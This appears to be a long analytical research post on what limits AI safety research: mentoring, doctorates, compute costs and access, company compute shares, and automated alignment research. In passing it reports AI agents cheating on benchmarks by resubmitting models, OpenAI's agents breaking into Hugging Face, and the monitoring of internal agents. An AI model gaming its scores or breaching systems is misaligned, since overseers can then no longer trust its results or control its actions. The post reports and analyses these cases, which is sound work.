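Universities may have fewer academics willing to supervise safety students than they used to. One commenter on Gleave's post observed that many were leaving for companies. When a professor joins a company's safety team, the field gains a full-time researcher but may lose a supervisor of future researchers.

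### Senior judgement once AI does research

The case against long training is weaker if AI takes over the work of junior researchers before that of senior ones. Employers told MATS in late 2025 that senior engineers used AI coding tools far better than junior engineers did, who often accepted badly designed code that someone later had to rewrite. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, but to value good research judgement more.

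Todd describes a similar pattern in other jobs. Radiologists in the United States are still in demand, he says, because they spend only about a third of their time analysing images, the part AI does well. He expects partial automation to raise productivity and pay in many jobs until AI can do the whole job, when employment and pay would both fall. If research follows this pattern, senior researchers would be most valuable just before AI could replace them. How long that period lasts depends on how far AI's research judgement lags behind its coding, which nobody can forecast well.

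AI could also change how long training takes. A student whose AI tools run each experiment in a week would get feedback on ideas much sooner and could learn much faster. But students who let the tools make every decision might learn very little, and employers who no longer need juniors for routine work may not hire them at all. Funders might then have to pay for training that employers used to provide.

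### Changing advice on doctorates

In 2017, 80,000 Hours' *Machine Learning PhDs* called machine learning one of the best doctoral subjects for people with a quantitative background who wanted to do good. In *PhD or programming?*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed Ziegler and Catherine Olsson, who had both left doctorates to become engineers at AI companies. Ziegler thought many others could take the same shortcut. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' *AI safety researcher career review* later suggested that the profile say more about other options and the downsides of starting a doctorate when AI might arrive soon.

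80,000 Hours now recommends a doctorate mainly to people who want to lead research. In its technical career guide, it calls the degree "practically the default" for them, but says that most jobs don't require one and that engineers can often learn more at work. In May 2026, 80,000 Hours was also promoting a guide to entering AI safety in three months. These recommendations are consistent, because three months may be enough to find a first job but not to become a research lead.

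Gleave thinks that too few people do doctorates, and that those who want to lead research usually learn more from a doctorate than from independent work or carrying out other people's projects. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, from late 2024, encouraged people finishing programmes such as MATS to apply, even if a doctorate was not their first choice. It pointed out that they would not start for almost a year, so those who were unsure would lose little by applying while they looked for jobs.

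*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who quit a doctorate in AI safety in Germany, argues by contrast that academics often can't tell which problems matter at the companies, that most of their papers have no practical effect, and that doctorates are bad for many students' mental health. One reader replied that, for people without a doctorate, a doctoral position is the easiest research funding to get. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* argues that bachelor's and master's degrees are usually a better use of time, but that a doctorate is sometimes worth starting and not finishing.

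One commenter on Gleave's post also said that many doctoral programs teach bad methods and unclear writing, and sometimes encourage fraud. Gleave agreed that students should avoid research groups that do this, but said that doctoral students learn basic habits, such as comparing results with a baseline and repeating experiments, that AI safety researchers without this training often lack. Comparing papers by AI safety researchers with and without doctoral training could test this with fairly little effort.

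The post against doctorates also contains a good argument for them. A student who cares about AI safety may take a university place that would otherwise have gone to someone with no interest in it, whereas a safety organisation would probably have hired another safety researcher. The student also gets years of supervision from a professor who may never have worked on AI safety. In the growth model, an existing senior researcher has to train each new one. Doctorates relax that limit, so they could be valuable to the field even if they train people more slowly than the best company jobs.

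## Access to compute and frontier models

A doctoral student who can design good safety experiments still needs compute to run them. For many projects, a few thousand dollars' worth of rented chips is enough. Others need chips that an AI company has already assigned to another team, or access to the internals of a model that the company keeps private, and a grant can't buy either.

### What safety experiments cost

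AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Safety researchers use GPUs to train models, test how they behave and record what happens inside them. The estimates below are rough. They assume that a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory costs $3 an hour to rent, and they leave out failed runs, which could easily double the bill.

Theoretical work needs almost no compute. Someone who trains dozens of tiny networks to see when they learn the wrong goal might use one GPU for 500 hours.

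Interpretability research on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, depends mostly on having enough GPU memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Two GPUs can barely hold it, and four leave room to record its internal activity. A model with a trillion weights would need about 16 GPUs, even at one byte per weight.

Training a model from scratch costs far more. A rule of thumb gives the amount of work:

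calculations = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

For each token (a word or part of a word), training a model takes about six calculations per weight, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve the weights. Training a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²² calculations. A GPU that does 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would need about 29,000 hours, which would cost about $87,500 at $3 an hour. A study that trained the model in ten different ways, to find out which ones make it deceptive, would cost ten times as much.

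| Study | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 0 | $0 |
| Experiments on tiny networks | 500 | $1,500 |
| Interpretability, 70 billion weights, 1,000 hours | 4,000 | $12,000 |
| Interpretability, a trillion weights, 1,000 hours | 16,000 | $48,000 |
| Extra training of a 70-billion-weight model on a billion tokens | 300 | $900 |
| Training a 7-billion-weight model from scratch ten times | 292,000 | $875,000 |
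| Running a commercial model on 10,000 tasks in 20 versions | None rented | $100,000 |

The last row assumes 50,000 tokens per run and a price of $10 per million tokens. Extra training is cheap because the developer has already paid for the original training. A researcher can afford to test whether a little more training makes a finished model less honest, but would need much more money to find out how the dishonesty arose.

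### What academics can use

*$100K or 100 Days* (2024) reports an April 2024 survey of academic AI researchers. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. That is enough for the smaller interpretability study if the researcher can keep booking them, but training the 7-billion-weight model once would take ten months. Most respondents relied on their institution's own chips, and very few rented cloud chips. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites what seems to be the same survey and adds that 85% had no cloud budget. The survey's organizers recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels, so its percentages are only a rough guide.

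Many universities have larger shared clusters. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), says these typically have a few hundred GPUs, which researchers book with an allowance of credits or hours. Some academics also use companies' clusters through internships or joint projects, but can't always publish the results.

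*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that access to GPUs was very unequal among NLP researchers. Of the 229 who reported a number, 62% had fewer than eight GPUs, while 15 people had 86% of the total, which was about 11,200. The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, because someone who reports access to 3,000 GPUs presumably shares them with colleagues. Researchers at large companies had more GPUs than academics, but were only slightly less likely to say that more compute could make their research more valuable. Since nearly everyone would like more compute, a researcher's wish for it is weak evidence that compute limits their work.

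### Public programmes

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computing, data and models. It began as a pilot in January 2024, with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to NSF, which leads it, the pilot has supported over 800 research projects. It was due to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that NSF is making it permanent.

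NSF planned to spend up to $35 million over five years on a centre to run the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* notes that this money can't pay for research or new infrastructure, so it adds staff and coordination but no chips. NAIRR also serves all kinds of AI research, so safety researchers have to compete with other AI researchers for access.

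Shared computing doesn't always reach the researchers who have the least computing of their own. From 2014 to 2023, the American universities that do the most research accounted for about 71% of the users of national computing resources and roughly three-quarters of the computing time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* These universities also employ many of the people who need large computers, so the figures don't show how many researchers elsewhere wanted time and couldn't get it.

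Britain's Alignment Project is smaller but pays specifically for AI safety. The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 with £15 million, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* names Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic as its compute suppliers. AWS contributed £5 million in cloud credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). In 2025 AISI offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million and was supporting 60 projects in eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026).

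AWS's credits would give each of the 60 projects about £83,000 ($110,000) if divided equally. That would pay for nine of the smaller interpretability studies in the table, but only one run of the 7-billion-weight model. An equal division would waste much of the compute because some theoretical projects need no chips, but the institute can give more to projects that need it. The grants also include mentorship from the institute's scientists, which helps with the shortage of mentors.

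### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Researchers inside AI companies need permission to use their employers' computing clusters, which are some of the largest in the world. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, it disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 members.

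Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said it never received anything close to the promised 20%. Executives also routinely refused the team's requests for extra GPUs between the company's quarterly budgets. One source said the lack of chips had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote publicly that it was sometimes "struggling for compute".

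Nobody had told the team how to count the 20% of compute that OpenAI had promised it over four years. It could have meant 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. At an even pace, the team would have been due about 4% of the July 2023 total by May 2024. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1% to 2% of compute. If that is a share of OpenAI's 2024 compute, which had probably grown since July 2023, the team may have been closer to the even pace than it seems. But OpenAI closed the team more than three years before the promise ran out, and no public evidence shows that other alignment researchers received the rest.

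OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the promise differently in August 2024. His post, reproduced in Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*, said the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". This is easier to meet because it could include filters and tests for current products as well as research on future systems, but it is a bigger promise if it refers to all the compute OpenAI has at any given time. If a company's compute triples every year, 20% of what it had at the start is less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two.

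Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports a separate, more recent figure of about 20% for the extra computing that OpenAI needs for its new safety monitoring. The company might count this towards Altman's later promise, but it gives safety researchers no chips for their own experiments.

### How companies divide their chips now

Anthropic has published one of the few current figures on the share of compute that goes to safety. In a sample week of July 2026, safety received about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted research as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26%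 of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also warned that some safety research depends more on people than on compute. A single week could also be atypical.

Even a small share of a company's research budget can be a lot of money. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a third of that went to research, 6% of the research budget would be $200 million in three months, more than five times the whole Alignment Project. An alignment researcher who wants to run large experiments therefore has a strong reason to join a company. But a high total doesn't mean that every safety team gets the compute it needs. A record of the requests that managers refused would be better evidence of whether teams do.

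OpenAI's researchers also have to apply to senior executives for computing credits. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) cites several people who said that researchers working on anything other than language models often got too few credits or none. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, disputed this, saying that long-term research still received most of the company's compute. The dispute wasn't specifically about safety teams, but it shows how researchers at a very rich company can still be short of compute.

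Slowing one dangerous project may not free chips for safety. In August 2026 OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure environments, and the number of GPUs assigned to models of that class fell by 59% within a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed GPUs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

The AI Futures Project has proposed requiring companies to reserve a minimum share of compute for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks where the extra chips should come from. Taking them from customers worsens their service now. Taking them from capability research delays better models, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait. In Gan's model, taking chips from customers does less harm if they would gain a lot from the better models,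 and otherwise it makes sense to cut capability research too. Under the model's main assumptions, moving customers' chips to safety early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. These numbers depend on how much an extra chip improves safety, which nobody has measured.

### Access to the strongest models

More GPUs won't help a researcher who needs the weights or training records of a company's best model, but open-weight models are a good substitute for many purposes. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the Chinese company DeepSeek described its v3.2 model as only slightly behind the best American ones when it released the model in December 2025. Anyone can examine such a model, retrain it or remove its safeguards. But investigators who want to know why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face need OpenAI's own records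 and models.

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give some outsiders internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff office space, company computers and internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR can publish without approval, but that Anthropic can require it to remove certain kinds of confidential information. Other evaluators get less access. For example, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

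Altman had also promised evaluators "employee-like access", but the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November are much narrower, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which sets out the terms.

| Evaluator | What it can use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal tools, and conversations with staff | No customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture |
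| METR at OpenAI | Saved copies of a model and records from the largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Unreleased models and training data, for four months | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unreleased models and alignment tests, for six weeks | No public results about internal-only models |
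| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI is also giving Apollo and Transluce the compute for their tests. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Her criticism seems a fair judgement of Altman's promise, though even this access is far more than most independent researchers have.

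A lack of time can limit outside researchers as much as a lack of permission. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

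Better security may make access harder to arrange. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports that Anthropic has built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments. This should make the weights harder to steal, but every outsider who works with them will need more vetting and supervision.

### Whether compute limits independent researchers now

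For most independent projects, compute is a small part of the cost. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year including overheads, six months of work costs $100,000, and compute for the smaller interpretability study adds $12,000. A funder that can afford the researcher can almost certainly afford the GPUs. As open-weight models improve, outsiders can also answer more questions without a company's help. In these cases, a good supervisor is probably harder to find than compute.

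The counterargument is that researchers choose projects they can afford. If few independent groups train large models from scratch, that may be because they never considered a study that would cost $875,000. Small budgets like Coordinal Research's, which had to cover both computing and salaries, narrow the choice further. An academic with four GPUs and no cloud budget may also have no funder to ask, even if a large foundation would be willing to pay.

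The chip shortage of 2026 strengthens this argument, but mostly for expensive experiments. If GPU rents doubled to $6 an hour, the six-month interpretability project would cost 11% more. If two researchers spent the same six months on the ten training runs, their total cost would rise by 81%, from about $1.1 million to $1.95 million. They would also need about 290 GPUs for six weeks, and a cloud company with few to spare may prefer a customer who will rent thousands for a year.

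Compute limits independent research on how training makes large models dangerous, but it probably isn't the main limit on theory, interpretability or ordinary tests of models. Foundations could help by renting a large block of GPUs in advance and letting grantees share it. They would then need experienced researchers to advise them on which experiments should get the most GPU time.

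## Whether AI research assistants make compute the scarce input

For most AI safety projects today, researchers cost far more than compute. AI systems that do research could reverse this. As they take over tasks such as searching the literature, writing code and running experiments, a group can buy research labour for a few dollars an hour. It would then have more ideas and labour than it could use, and its progress would depend on compute, which it needs to run both experiments and the AI researchers.

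The size of this effect depends on how easily labour can substitute for compute. The table applies the earlier CES formula to research labour and compute for experiments, with equal weights. A lab starts with one unit of each, so its output is 1, and then its labour grows while its compute stays the same.

| σ | Twice the labour | Ten times | A hundred times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
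| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

If σ is 0.5, an unlimited supply of free researchers could at most double the lab's output. If σ is 2, output can keep growing without more chips, perhaps because more careful researchers design smaller experiments that answer the same questions.

Compute becomes more valuable in both cases. With ten times the labour, an extra chip adds 3.3 times as much output as before if σ is 0.5, and 2.1 times as much if σ is 2. AI researchers would therefore make labs willing to pay more for chips, whatever the elasticity.

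The formula also treats labour as separate from compute, although AI research assistants use compute themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not give the starting share, so the assistants may still use a small part of the total.

### Estimates from AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development without more chips. They tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their model, such a speedup is plausible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, it requires each improvement in algorithms to make the next one easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible.

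Whitfill and Wu estimate how easily compute and labour replace each other from how companies respond to prices. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ percent more compute per employee. In their 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies increased their compute per employee by even more. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily.

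They then replaced the amount of research compute with the number of experiments a lab could run on models nearly as large as its best one. They did this because a lab may need to test new ideas at that size, and the best models keep growing. The estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

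The answer depends on whether compute is measured in chips or in large experiments, because their prices moved in opposite directions. If compute becomes 30% cheaper in a year when the largest models need four times as much of it, an experiment on a full-size model costs 2.8 times as much. Companies bought more chips as chips became cheaper, but they also kept paying for large experiments as those became more expensive, as they would if researchers could not replace them.

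The data can't show which description is better. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same in every company and year, so the data contain no variation in the input that matters most. They acknowledge that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong for this reason.

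The assumed ratio of experiment compute to training compute, one to three, is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. The two figures may define experiments differently. A wrong ratio would also do little harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

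The higher estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across such checks, but 0.89 is below 1, where a ceiling exists. With data only from 2020 onwards, the estimate was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. Their headcounts also include operations and product staff.

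Whitfill and Wu both co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls their findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute, use AI labour to make such an experiment cheaper, or ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers or twice the compute. Surveying managers would be easiest but probably least useful. As the table shows, doubling labour multiplies output by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 if σ is 2, and no manager can guess that precisely. A tenfold increase in labour separates the two cases much better, and AI agents make one affordable. A nonprofit could give 5 agents and 50 agents the same GPU budget and compare their results.

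*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human researchers but leaves the limits set by experimental compute to later work.

### Automated alignment research

The best evidence on AI doing safety research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study by Anthropic and its fellowship programme. In the study, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery of users and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw the score and tried again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate check rejected methods that damaged the model's general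 abilities.

The agents improved the scores for all ten faults. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not see their results and improve their ideas. The agents also had about 150 scored attempts per fault, and the best of 150 noisy scores will look better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

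An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960. If a GPU rents for $4 an hour, 150 half-hour training runs would add $300. The whole search would then cost about $1,260, excluding compute for scoring, which is about as much as paying one of the researchers for an eight-hour day.

This was possible because each experiment was small. If each needed 50 GPU-hours instead of half an hour, the same 150 runs would cost $30,000, and running the agents would account for only 3% of the bill. Chen and colleagues expect harder problems to need large experiments like these, since some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Compute would then limit automated safety research, as the argument predicts.

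The study also included a test closer to what AI companies need. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data and raised the model's score on an automated safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. But Sonnet was optimising for that same audit, which covered only the ten faults, so the result doesn't show that it had nearly replaced Anthropic's safety training.

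### Open-ended research

Agents have done much worse when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about language model personas and the other about detecting when data has changed. They gave an agent running on Opus 4.8 six days for each, with $3,000 to run the model and separate GPU credits. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

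They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty GPU setups and running hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who had made predictions beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were sensible and resembled the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too soon and wrote up weak negative results. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

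Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget, so more compute would probably not have saved either paper. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent ran out of money in just over two days. It had spent most of its budget switching between ideas and had little left to test its chosen method properly, so either a larger budget or a better plan might have helped.

Two research questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The researchers published the reviews and most of the records so that others could check their reading, and they plan to test newer models. Together with the Anthropic study, the results suggest that agents are already useful when someone can write a good test in advance, but much less useful when the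 hard part is deciding what to test.

### The companies' own measures

Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Anthropic figures reported in Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, AI at least did large parts under close direction, but it was not fully autonomous in any area.

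Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. These measure who does the work, but not how much faster the research goes. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that research productivity rose about 9% for each point Claude models gained on a common index of AI capabilities. They spread the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff attributed to Claude, which they consider very likely an overestimate, over the 16 points Claude models had gained since early 2025. In their model, AI progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips only if the gain exceeded 15% per point. The recent gain may be higher than the 9% average, since the newest models seem to help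 more than earlier ones did.

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that current trends point towards an AI system able to develop its own successor, "given enough compute". The Decoder reports that the company also considered whether shortages of chips and energy would slow progress, but thought this unlikely because it had seen no sign of a slowdown.

### Senior judgement and checking

If AI makes research labour abundant, the scarce input could instead be people able to direct and check it. This has already happened with code at Anthropic, where human review has become the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company described this as a case of Amdahl's law, by which the steps that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. If review takes a fifth of a project's time, even instant coding can make the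 project at most five times as fast.

In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents wrote a short paper for each of 1,601 methods. At half an hour each, reading them all would take one person 20 weeks of full-time work and cost $120,000 at the study's rate of pay. This cost is nearly ten times my earlier estimate for running all ten searches.

The study avoided this burden by using benchmarks and AI monitors for most of the checking. The monitors caught 39 cases of cheating, such as resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, though nobody can count the cases they missed. Anthropic also uses AI to monitor the roughly 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any time. Its system flags about 100,000 records of their activity each week, and people review about 50 of the most serious.

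*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents could make systematic errors on the most important questions in alignment research without people or other agents noticing, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. These errors could occur in vague tasks whose results are hard to judge, such as deciding whether the evidence as a whole shows that a new model is safe. A company might then release a dangerous model because it wrongly believed the research had succeeded. More compute would produce more of this research without making it more reliable.

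Some evidence counts against the view that senior judgement will be the limit. Chen and colleagues started 30 searches from human ideas and let agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. But people had already chosen the faults and the benchmarks, which may be where their judgement matters most, and the researchers who supplied the ideas may not have been the field's strongest. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers noticed many of the same flaws as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both papers they reviewed were bad, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

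### Junior and senior roles

Employers told MATS that experienced engineers already gain the most from AI tools. Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. The companies still wanted Iterators, but expected AI to replace most of their skills within a few years. They were starting to look for Iterators with exceptional research taste, or people who could also set a new direction.

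Juniors could lose supervision to AI agents even if the agents are no better at research. In the earlier example, 20 seniors could each supervise five juniors. Having 1,000 agents available would add nothing if each needed as much attention as a junior. If each needed only a tenth as much, the same seniors could direct 1,000 agents instead of 100 juniors. An hour spent supervising a junior would then displace ten times as much research as it does when the alternative is supervising another junior.

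This would make senior researchers more valuable and discourage them from training successors. Junior researchers would still have useful work if they could take over some of the checking, for example by repeating an agent's experiment or looking for flaws in a benchmark. Fellowships could teach these skills and test whether applicants can find the mistake in a convincing AI-written result.

### Whether safety work needs less compute

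If safety research depends more on people and less on compute, as Anthropic says some of it does, AI labour could help safety more than it helps capability research. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 0.5 for both, but compute has a weight of 0.1 in safety research and 0.5 in capability research. With compute fixed, ten times the labour would multiply safety output by 5.3 and capability output by 1.8. Adding still more labour could raise these multiples to at most 10 and 2.

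Anthropic's figures fit this idea loosely. Safety's share of compute was about twice as high in AI-driven research as in AI research overall. This could mean safety work uses more AI labour per experiment, but safety tasks may instead have been easier to hand over to AI.

Small experiments also seem to work for some safety problems, since the agents' training methods helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the original models had only about 2 to 7 billion weights, and a model with a trillion weights is more than 100 times larger, so a method could easily fail somewhere in between. Safety work on the strongest models may therefore need nearly as much compute per experiment as capability work.

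AI companies are the obvious source of compute for safety research, but they would have to take it from research that improves their products, at a time when AI labour was making each chip more valuable to them. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly received far less compute than the company had promised, even before AI agents could do much research.

Foundations can pay for agents outside the companies. At $4 an hour, an agent running all year costs about $35,000, so $100 million would pay for roughly 2,850 of them, not counting the cost of experiments. That is about the number of people in the field, by the higher estimates. Matching Anthropic's 30,000 agents would cost over $1 billion a year, roughly the total Coefficient plans to give to AI safety in 2026.

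However, money may not buy access to the best agents. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Such limits may slow people who want to build dangerous systems, but they also affect independent safety researchers, who need agents with many of the same skills. Companies could give vetted safety groups access to the unrestricted models, much as Anthropic already gives METR access to its internal tools.
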